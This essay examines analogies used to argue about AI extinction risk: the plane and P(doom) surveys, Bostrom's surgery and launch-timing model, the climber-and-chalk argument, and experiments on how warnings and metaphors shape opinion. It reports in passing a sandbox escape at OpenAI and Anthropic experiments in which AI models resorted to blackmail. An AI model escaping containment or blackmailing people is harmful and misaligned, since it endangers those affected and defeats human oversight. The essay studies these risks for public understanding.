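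A passenger's decision can depend on which average she uses. If one engineer puts the chance of a crash at zero, another puts it at 20 percent and she trusts them equally, her own estimate should be the mean, 10 percent. Someone who trusted all 1,321 researchers equally would likewise use their mean, 16.2 percent. If her break-even probability were 10 percent, she would refuse the gamble using the mean but accept it using the median. She might have good reasons not to trust them equally, though, since a minority of very high answers pulls up the mean.

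Some critics suspect that worried people were more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts points out that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result. It doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and AI Impacts itself describes expert forecasts as inconsistent and unreliable.

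Wording may matter even more than the two versions suggest. In a separate study, people gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower after they had seen the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001 percent is unlikely to write 5 percent. It adds that the researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These points are reassuring about the survey's respondents, but they can't show which form of the question gives the better answer.

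O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities because they think it hides the variety of researchers' concerns. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Three percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. Grace considers her survey stronger, partly because its response rate was 15 percent, compared with 4 percent for theirs.

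The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. But the newer survey suggests that few researchers felt like passengers on a plane that might be about to crash.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. By the break-even formula, a researcher who held this view and also gave extinction a 5 percent chance would be consistent only if she thought extinction was at most 19 times as bad as success would be good. Some researchers may believe that, and others may never have compared their two answers.

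When Kauk put the general question to 241 language models, the median answer was also 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published. If so, a chatbot's answer shouldn't be added to the survey as another engineer's independent estimate.

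### Counted crashes and estimated ones

The day after the New York Times essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the plane comparison "wildly misleading". He argued that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and plenty of data, whereas the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers".

Investigators can estimate a plane's chance of crashing by dividing the number of crashes by the number of flights. There is no comparable record of civilisations that built superintelligence, so the 10 percent figure for AI is a judgement about a single case. Axios notes that, inside an AI lab, a P(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A listener who pictures a plane is likely to take the figure as something much closer to a measurement.

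But a judgement about risk can be useful before anyone can count the failures. Price recalls that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was roughly right, and the managers, who were under pressure to launch, had underestimated the risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

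Those engineers knew their plane and had tested its parts. AI researchers can't know a system that doesn't exist yet in the same way, and Price acknowledges that their link to the technology is less direct. Their estimates deserve less trust than the engineers' did, but the true risk isn't necessarily lower.

How much the weakness of the surveys damages the argument depends on the break-even probability, the level of risk above which the trip is no longer worth taking. If an engineer admitted that she had made up her 10 percent and couldn't calculate the real figure, most passengers would still stay off the plane, since even a much smaller risk would be too high for an ordinary trip. Her admission would matter far more if the trip were worth taking at any risk below 5 percent. So the weakness of the surveys doesn't justify ignoring the danger, but it is a reason not to use them as proof that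 the gamble is a bad one.

### The bowl of Skittles

An analogy can also imply a false frequency. In September 2016 Donald Trump Jr., whose father was running for president, posted a picture of a bowl of Skittles, a brand of sweets. In the text, he asked whether you would take a handful if you knew that just three would kill you, and called this "our Syrian refugee problem".

The text didn't give the total number of sweets, so viewers had to estimate it from the picture. An ordinary bowl holds a few hundred, which would make about one in a hundred deadly.

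That same month, in *Terrorism and Immigration* (2016), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had estimated that an American's chance of being killed by a refugee in a terrorist attack on US soil was about one in 3.64 billion a year. He based this on a count of the victims of such attacks by foreign-born people from 1975 to 2015. If eating one sweet represented a year of that risk, a bowl with three deadly sweets would have to hold almost 11 billion.

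Past attacks can't prove that future refugees will be equally harmless, and Nowrasteh's figure covered refugees from every country. But anyone who thought the bowl was accurate would have to explain why the danger had become tens of millions of times greater, which the picture let its author avoid doing.

The Skittles analogy also left out the gain from taking the risk, as the poisoned glass does. Someone who refuses the Skittles gives up only a few sweets, but a country that refuses refugees may leave them in a war.

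Harris and Raskin were more honest with the plane than the bowl's users were, since they stated their number and took it from a survey. But nobody can check that number against past records, as Nowrasteh could for the bowl with 41 years of data.

### Boarding later

A passenger at the gate has to decide immediately whether to take the whole flight, whereas AI developers can wait, release systems in stages or let outsiders inspect them first. Price pointed out in 2023 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was "not launching tomorrow".

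His own example of a launch shows why this matters. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for its booster rockets, warned that the weather was too cold for the seals. They wanted to postpone the flight, not to end the shuttle programme. A NASA manager asked whether they expected him to wait until April. The delay would have done very little harm compared with the loss of seven astronauts' lives.

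The break-even formula leaves out the option of waiting, but it is easy to add. If success is worth G and disaster would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the break-even probability is 10 percent. At a present risk of 5 percent, going ahead now is worth 0.95G − 0.05 × 9G, or 0.5G, so the gamble is better than never going ahead. If a year of inspections would lose 0.05G in benefits but cut the risk to 4 percent, waiting is worth 0.96G − 0.04 × 9G − 0.05G, or 0.55G, which is more than going ahead now.

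Even someone willing to fly should therefore wait for the inspection. With these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than half a percentage point. If it doesn't lower the risk at all, because developers do no safety work that year, it only postpones the benefits. The urgency of a delay depends on how much safer it would make the plane, and a P(doom) of 10 percent doesn't measure that.

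Experts seem to think that precautions would help. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 kinds of risk for the following five years. The specialists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent for 18 of the risks if nothing changed, but for only five with practical precautions.

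One of the researchers, Neil Thompson, said that people in aviation or nuclear power would treat risks at that level as intolerable, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). But "catastrophic" in the study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. The study supports precautions against serious harm in the near future, but it doesn't confirm the 10 percent chance of extinction in the plane comparison.

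AI researchers also seem to have become more willing to wait. In the 2023 survey, about 35 percent said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and about 38 percent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Just as a passenger can want to reach her destination and still ask the airline to check the engines, researchers can want a delay and still think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, as most researchers thought in 2024.

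Harari and colleagues wanted a delay too. They called for moving "at whatever speed enables us to get this right" and said that the first step is to buy time. Holt's wish to stay at the gate was a natural response to their plane analogy, but it was more drastic than the policy they proposed.

Test pilots fly a new aircraft model before it carries passengers, and if it crashes, everyone else is still alive to learn from the wreckage. AI developers can't test a superintelligence this way if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that engineers will get only one try.

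## Analogies that argue the other way: the surgery patient and the climber

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the risks of AI, argues that humanity, unlike a passenger who stays at the gate, has no safe place to wait, because disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day. Some writers, including Stuart Russell, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to a risky bypass operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill her, but without it she will die of the disease, and success would give her many more years in better health.

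Bostrom also reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone would die at once and leave no descendants, whereas Bostrom means that each person now alive will die eventually and new generations will take their place.

He can compare these outcomes directly because his paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He says he wouldn't endorse this view on its own, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He had planned a second analysis that also counted future generations, but set it aside.

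### A break-even point of 97 percent

In Bostrom's simplest case, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

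(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The break-even formula from the plane analogy gives this threshold for a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

The break-even risk depends heavily on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, that risk would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

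A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the formula in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rates two options as equal. The first is a 97 percent chance that everybody dies and a 3 percent chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people are certain to die and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option appalling, but it guarantees that some people survive.

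Bostrom replied that the formula shows only which risks raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it means that we can't use the 97 percent figure to settle whether to build superintelligence.

### When to wait a year

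A patient can also postpone her operation in the hope that surgeons will improve. Suppose the disease has a probability m of killing her within a year, and the operation would kill her today with probability p. If she has it today, her chance of survival is 1 − p. If she waits a year, and the operation's risk falls to p′, she has to survive both the year and the operation, so her chance is (1 − m)(1 − p′). Waiting is better when

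(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

When m is small, this means she should wait if the operation's risk will fall by more than about m(1 − p) during the year.

For example, suppose m is 1 percent and p is 20 percent. If she has the operation today, she has an 80 percent chance of surviving. If she waits a year, she has a 99 percent chance of living long enough to have it. She should therefore wait if the surgeons can reduce p by more than about 0.8 percentage points in that year, to below 19.2 percent.

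The urgency in this analogy comes from the harm caused by delay, m. A more dangerous operation slightly strengthens the case for waiting, since a patient who will probably die in surgery loses less by dying of the disease first. The table applies the rule to an operation with a 20 percent risk. The figures for the dying patient and for humanity are invented.

| Who is waiting | Chance of dying in a year (m) | Fall in risk that justifies a year's wait |
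|---|---|---|
| A patient with months to live | 80% | No fall is large enough |
| The average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 2 points |
| The world's population at its present death rate | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| Humanity as a whole, facing extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| A healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.06 points |

Bostrom's heart patient belongs in the first row because she would live only "several more months" without the operation. His model describes someone with 40 years left, so the image conveys much more urgency than the model supports.

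His timing model uses the same rule, except that it counts the year spent waiting as a year of life, which lowers the fall in risk needed to justify waiting by about 0.07 percentage points. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent and safety researchers cut it by a tenth each year. The risk falls by about two points in the first year, so waiting is only just worthwhile. The best time to launch in the model is after eight months, when the risk is almost 19 percent. If the risk is 50 percent and researchers cut it by only a hundredth each year, it is best to launch immediately.

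The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, it assumes that everyone alive has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. In a population of eight billion, that would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the population. Most people alive today are much more likely to die decades from now than soon.

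Putting 0.8 percent into his formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But on these assumptions, even someone who cares only about existing people has a good reason to wait for years.

### Fast to the harbour, then a pause

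Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), then pause briefly before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use its abilities to help them. He thinks progress will slow once they have solved the easier problems.

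In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available. Researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. A risk of 20 percent would fall to about 10.5 percent in those 16 months, and under the model that is the best time to launch. If AGI were ten years away but people could bring it forward to today, the best choice under the model would be to do so and then pause for the same 16 months.

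These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how quickly research would make AGI safer. The recommended wait also depends on how people value the years they might gain. The next table shows Bostrom's results if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the model counts | Wait if the risk is 20% | Wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
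| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom also considers basing the launch date on safety tests, so that developers launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. He notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

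Arranging the pause is the harder problem. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause, because this requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any such lead is now "a small number of months", which is shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends. A longer pause would need the cooperation of rivals or governments. By analogy with a ship that enters the harbour at speed and needs a long distance to stop, they would have to agree on the pause well before AGI arrived.

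He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. It could push research into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI leapt ahead when the pause ended. The pause might also become permanent. One reader objected that several of these describe failed pauses. They do, but governments can only attempt a pause and have to consider what happens if the attempt fails.

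### One patient or eight billion

A surgery patient normally agrees to the operation, bears the risk herself and benefits if it succeeds. All three conditions are doubtful for superintelligence.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit complained on LessWrong that Bostrom's analysis leaves out what the patient wants. A count of healthy years doesn't capture people's wishes for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that a patient can find such an analysis useful and still make her own decision, and that his paper does discuss concern for relatives. He thinks this concern may roughly cancel out, because people who want more time for their grandchildren also want an early cure for their parents. But his reply doesn't solve the problem of consent. A surgeon who has calculated that an operation would probably help still needs the patient's permission, and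 eight billion people would give different answers.

They would also be right to give different answers. By the waiting rule, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should demand an improvement of about nine points before accepting a year's delay, whereas a healthy 20-year-old should wait for almost any improvement. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

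Even a successful treatment might not reach everyone. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Other readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI.

There may also be a safer treatment. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, but he doesn't estimate how likely that advance is. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, some of the benefit might arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom expects less from AI short of superintelligence in the short run, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

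The analogy leaves out future people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about people who may live in the distant future. But someone who cares less about future people can still care whether there will be any.

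Another reader rebuilt the model to see how much a modest concern for them would matter. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations should wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live for about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120. (The same reader found a misprint in Bostrom's results, where a wait of 14.3 years should be 31.4.)

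For humanity as a whole, m in the waiting rule is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys it. If this is far below the death rate for individuals, much smaller improvements in safety justify a delay. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was still surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks. That is a reason not to let whoever has the most to gain choose the deployment date.

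In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion "accelerationist", although he agrees that people should weigh the gains against the risks. Kulveit expected readers to repeat the surgery metaphor and forget its conditions. Something like this happened when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). His heading was that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". But Bostrom's paper states that its analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy.

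### The climber who is certain to fall

Bostrom's patient has a reason to accept danger sooner, while a second analogy gives a reason to withhold safety equipment. Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, developed it with Josh Dever in *AI Safety* (2024). They imagine a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. The chalk will help her climb higher, but she will still fall, and from higher up the fall could kill her. It would therefore be wrong to give her the chalk.

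The simple version of the argument assumes that we are certain of three things:

- she will fall
- the higher she is when she falls, the worse it will be
- the chalk will make her fall from higher up

Similarly, in the AI version, a system is growing more powerful and is certain to suffer a serious failure. The more powerful it is when it fails, the more harm it will do, so a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse.

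If all three assumptions are true, the conclusion follows. The premises of the climber analogy are written out, unlike those of the bus and poison analogies, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion can see what they have to deny. Cappelen and colleagues present the analogy as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise.

Their second version replaces most of the certainty with expectations. It has four premises:

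1. A failure is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

This version allows for luck, such as pillows or spikes at the foot of the cliff, so a high fall only has to be worse than a low one on average. But the first premise still requires complete certainty. For AI, the philosophers suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure.

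The argument doesn't apply to every kind of safety. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines fly larger planes, whose crashes kill more people, but the philosophers accept that the benefits of air travel outweigh this risk.

### Does she have to fall?

Critics whom Cappelen and colleagues call optimists deny the first premise. They have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Showing that safety work makes disasters rarer isn't enough, because a rarer disaster comes later, when AI is more powerful.

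A constant yearly risk, however small, eventually makes failure almost certain. But if the yearly risk starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 19 percent. The first premise therefore depends on whether something stops the yearly risk from falling towards zero.

As in *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers point to the fallible people and devices that safeguards depend on, which they now call "bottlenecks". They also argue that near-perfect safety requires fine control, while powerful systems can do damage at random. Hitting a tiny bullseye is likewise far harder than hitting the board. Using AI to improve safety might help, but the balance between protection and danger would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make one certain. Human error might keep the yearly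 risk above zero, or people might design systems in which no single error kills thousands.

The argument still holds if there is a little doubt about this. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a safety measure and a million with it. The measure would reduce expected deaths only if it had a better than 99 percent chance of preventing failure altogether. If the first failure would kill 500,000 people even without the measure, it would need only a better than 50 percent chance. So the case against the chalk depends on how much more harmful a fall becomes as the climber goes higher.

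The climber argument also weakens when the climber is already very high. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that once a fall is certain to be fatal, climbing higher can't make it much worse, though they think AI could do things worse than killing everyone. If extinction is the worst outcome, the argument applies mainly to safety work on systems that can't yet cause it. Once a system could kill everyone, delaying its failure at least gives people more time.

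### Nets, handles and second falls

A person at the foot of the cliff could put up a net instead of handing the climber chalk. Cappelen and colleagues call this response mitigation. They don't object to ordinary examples, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they doubt that mitigation could stop a final catastrophe, because undoing widespread damage takes even finer control than preventing it, and nobody can bring back the dead. They concede that some equipment, such as handles fixed to the rock, would both help the climber go higher and let her slow a fall, and they accept that providing such handles "could be a great idea".

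This concession matters because much real safety work may be more like handles than chalk. Training a chatbot to follow instructions could work like chalk, because it makes the chatbot easier to sell, which helps pay for more powerful models. Tools for detecting deception could also make a system easier to sell, but they might limit the harm when it misbehaves. The philosophers leave most of the work of sorting safety measures this way to others. Until somebody does it, their argument gives a reason to examine each measure but little support for a general case against safety research.

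The third premise compares only first failures. The philosophers test it with a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but it also saves 2,000 lives. Critics they call holists use this kind of case to argue that total harm is what counts.

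Cappelen and colleagues reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. A superintelligence might ignore us, or the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety could also attract funding, which could bring the final disaster forward. These are real possibilities, but they show that the argument needs a fifth premise, that an early failure will stop the climb, slow it down or teach the climber something.

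The events of 2026 give this mixed support. The Hugging Face break-in and the sandbox escape at OpenAI made developers more careful, although both were far too small to meet the philosophers' definition of a failure. But development continued, and nobody has shown that allowing a disaster that killed 10,000 people would prevent a larger one.

Other holists argue that the benefits of the climb could outweigh even a fatal fall. Bostrom makes a similar case on behalf of people who are already dying. In his view, the climber is ill and the medicine is at the top of the cliff. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a system powerful enough to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus, so it is dangerous to bet that the benefits will outweigh the harms.

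The climber could also come down, though the story rules this out by making her fall certain. The philosophers leave it to others to explore the response that humanity might choose not to build extremely powerful AI. They also say accepting their argument could lead to a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. Someone who believed the climber was certain to fall if she kept climbing would have a much better reason to help her down than to refuse her the chalk and wait.

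## What experiments show about warnings and metaphors

People use analogies like the climber, the bus and the vial to change minds, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether the bus or the vial does. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects the metaphors the public uses for AI. These show how people already think about AI, but not how a warning would affect them. The nearest evidence comes from studies of longer warnings about AI and from experiments on metaphors for crime, disease and climate change.

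### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

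About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies continue largely unimpeded. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the change, because the middle ranges are 20 points wide and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

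The people who knew least about the subject moved the most.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figure for experts rests on two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern is clearer but has two possible explanations. Newcomers may have moved furthest because they had the most to learn from good arguments, or because they were the least able to spot bad ones.

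People also rated how sure they were of their own estimates on a five-point scale. Someone can be completely sure that the risk is 5 percent, so a higher rating doesn't mean that a person thinks disaster is more likely. The average rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and among people with little prior familiarity it rose by 0.80. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive speaker can make listeners surer whether or not he is right.

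Harms would consider it a mistake for a lay reader to become as pessimistic as the book's authors. Few people in this audience seem to have done so. The audience's mean estimate after the event was still far below MIRI's.

The study has serious limits. It had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the event from that of answering the same question twice or feeling pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their initial median estimate was ten times that of AI researchers in the 2023 expert survey. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Respondents also reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might have been more willing to say they had known little.

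Even if carried out perfectly, this survey couldn't show what the vial analogy contributes, because the audience heard any analogies along with arguments, objections and replies, and nobody heard the arguments without the analogies. The survey also didn't measure urgency. The share of people who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, but a person can call something a priority without thinking that a year's delay would do much harm.

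### Changing the words or changing the content

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did separate wording from content. They randomly assigned US participants without a background in computer science to read seven or eight pages about AI. Of the 815 people whose answers they analysed, 718 read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

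Each explanation came in two versions with the same content. One used anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to machines. It said, for example, that nobody fully understands how these models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

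The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers pooled the data on the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

The remaining 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet containing extracts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. On five-point scales, these readers' view of AI's effect on society became 0.40 points less favourable, and their trust in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The evidence for both changes was strong. The data on safety testing, for instance, were about 37 times as likely if the packet had an effect as if it had none.

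The result closest to existential risk was a slight fall in agreement with statements about losing control of AI, from 3.21 to 3.07, after people read a packet that warned of this. Agreement probably fell because the statements became more extreme. Participants first judged mild ones, such as that people may become too reliant on AI, and after reading the packet they judged stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced systems off.

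Readers of the neutral packets answered the same questions, so their answers offer a way to correct for this. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group's answers only with its own earlier ones, but their raw figures allow a rough comparison with people who read about language models.

| Change after reading, in points | Neutral packets on language models | Doomsday packet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
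| Agreement that people may lose control | −0.35 | −0.14 | +0.21 |
| Trust in safety testing | +0.22 | −0.32 | −0.54 |
| Favourable view of AI's effect on society | +0.13 | −0.40 | −0.53 |

On this comparison the warnings probably did increase concern about losing control, though by less than they changed the other two views.

The bus analogy could do harm even if the facts around it are right, because it adds claims that a cliff exists, that the road leads to it and that braking has almost no downside. Readers might treat these claims as content rather than style. Rewriting "the model thinks" as "the model processes", by contrast, leaves the claims about AI much as they were. The Doomsday packet can't be used to separate the effect of analogies from that of evidence, because it mixed evidence with alarming comparisons, including one between AI and nuclear weapons.

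### Alarm, action and distraction

People can accept a warning and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person picked the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

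The researchers, who work for campaign and policy groups, suggest that people push away reminders of death, so a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch their attention and then lose it. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Respondents may instead have thought extinction less likely than losing a job. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so the weakest theme might still prompt more action than no message at all. Only three messages represented existential risk, a small sample of the ways to describe it.

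Another worry, raised by critics in *Nature* and *Scientific American*, is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines didn't change that.

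This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed supply of worry, so that more concern about extinction must mean less about discrimination or privacy. The experiments didn't study legislators or funders, who do face a trade-off because an hour or a grant spent on one problem isn't available for another. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

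### The dispute over beasts and viruses

To find out what an analogy adds to a warning, researchers have to change only the analogy. Psychologists have done this for other subjects, most famously crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a report that described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version were more likely to want more police, and readers of the virus version were more likely to want social reform. A single word was enough to produce the effect. People explained their choices by citing the statistics in the report instead of the metaphor.

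In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers found a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then ran four follow-up experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked about people's preferences beforehand. They found no effect of the metaphor. Support for tougher enforcement rose after people read about crime, whichever version they read.

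Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion on crime had shifted, so researchers needed up-to-date measures of it. They found the effect again with new materials. According to Liu and Chen (2023) in *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages*, a German-language replication study also supported their finding. The effect is probably real, but it can disappear when researchers change the materials.

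The dispute also shows why these experiments need a group that reads the facts without a metaphor. If readers of the beast and virus versions respond differently, either metaphor or both could be responsible. Without a plain version to compare against, researchers can't tell whether one metaphor raised concern or the other lowered it.

### War, races and approaching disasters

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because people disagree about how urgent it is. For *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave people a short article about US efforts to cut emissions. There were 3,000 participants, according to The Conversation. Those who read about a "war" against climate change saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a "race", and were more willing to change their behaviour. This held whether the article emphasised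 near or distant goals. Readers of a version without either metaphor tended to fall in between.

This result is surprising, since a race is about speed. It suggests that we can't judge how urgent an image will feel by how fast things move in it. It also means that the gap between war and race is larger than the effect the war metaphor had compared with a plain description.

*Thinking about the future* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) describes another experiment by the same three researchers, with wording closer to the bus analogy. Some of the 2,362 participants read the headline "We're moving quickly towards disaster", which would fit Russell's bus. Others read "Disaster quickly coming our way", which is closer to his asteroid. Two other groups read the same headlines with "slowly" in place of "quickly". The articles also gave 2025, 2040 or 2115 as the target date for cutting emissions.

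Readers rated climate change as slightly more serious when it was described as moving towards them than when they were described as moving towards it, a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen reader of the first version would rate the problem as more serious than a randomly chosen reader of the second about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the wording had no effect. The asteroid analogy might therefore alarm people a little more than the bus analogy, but few would notice the difference.

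More important for the bus analogy, speed had no overall effect on how serious people thought the problem was. Those who read about a "slow crawl" towards disaster were about as concerned as those who read about a race towards it. The target date made no detectable difference either, but it was the date of a policy goal, not of the disaster, so readers had less reason to respond to it.

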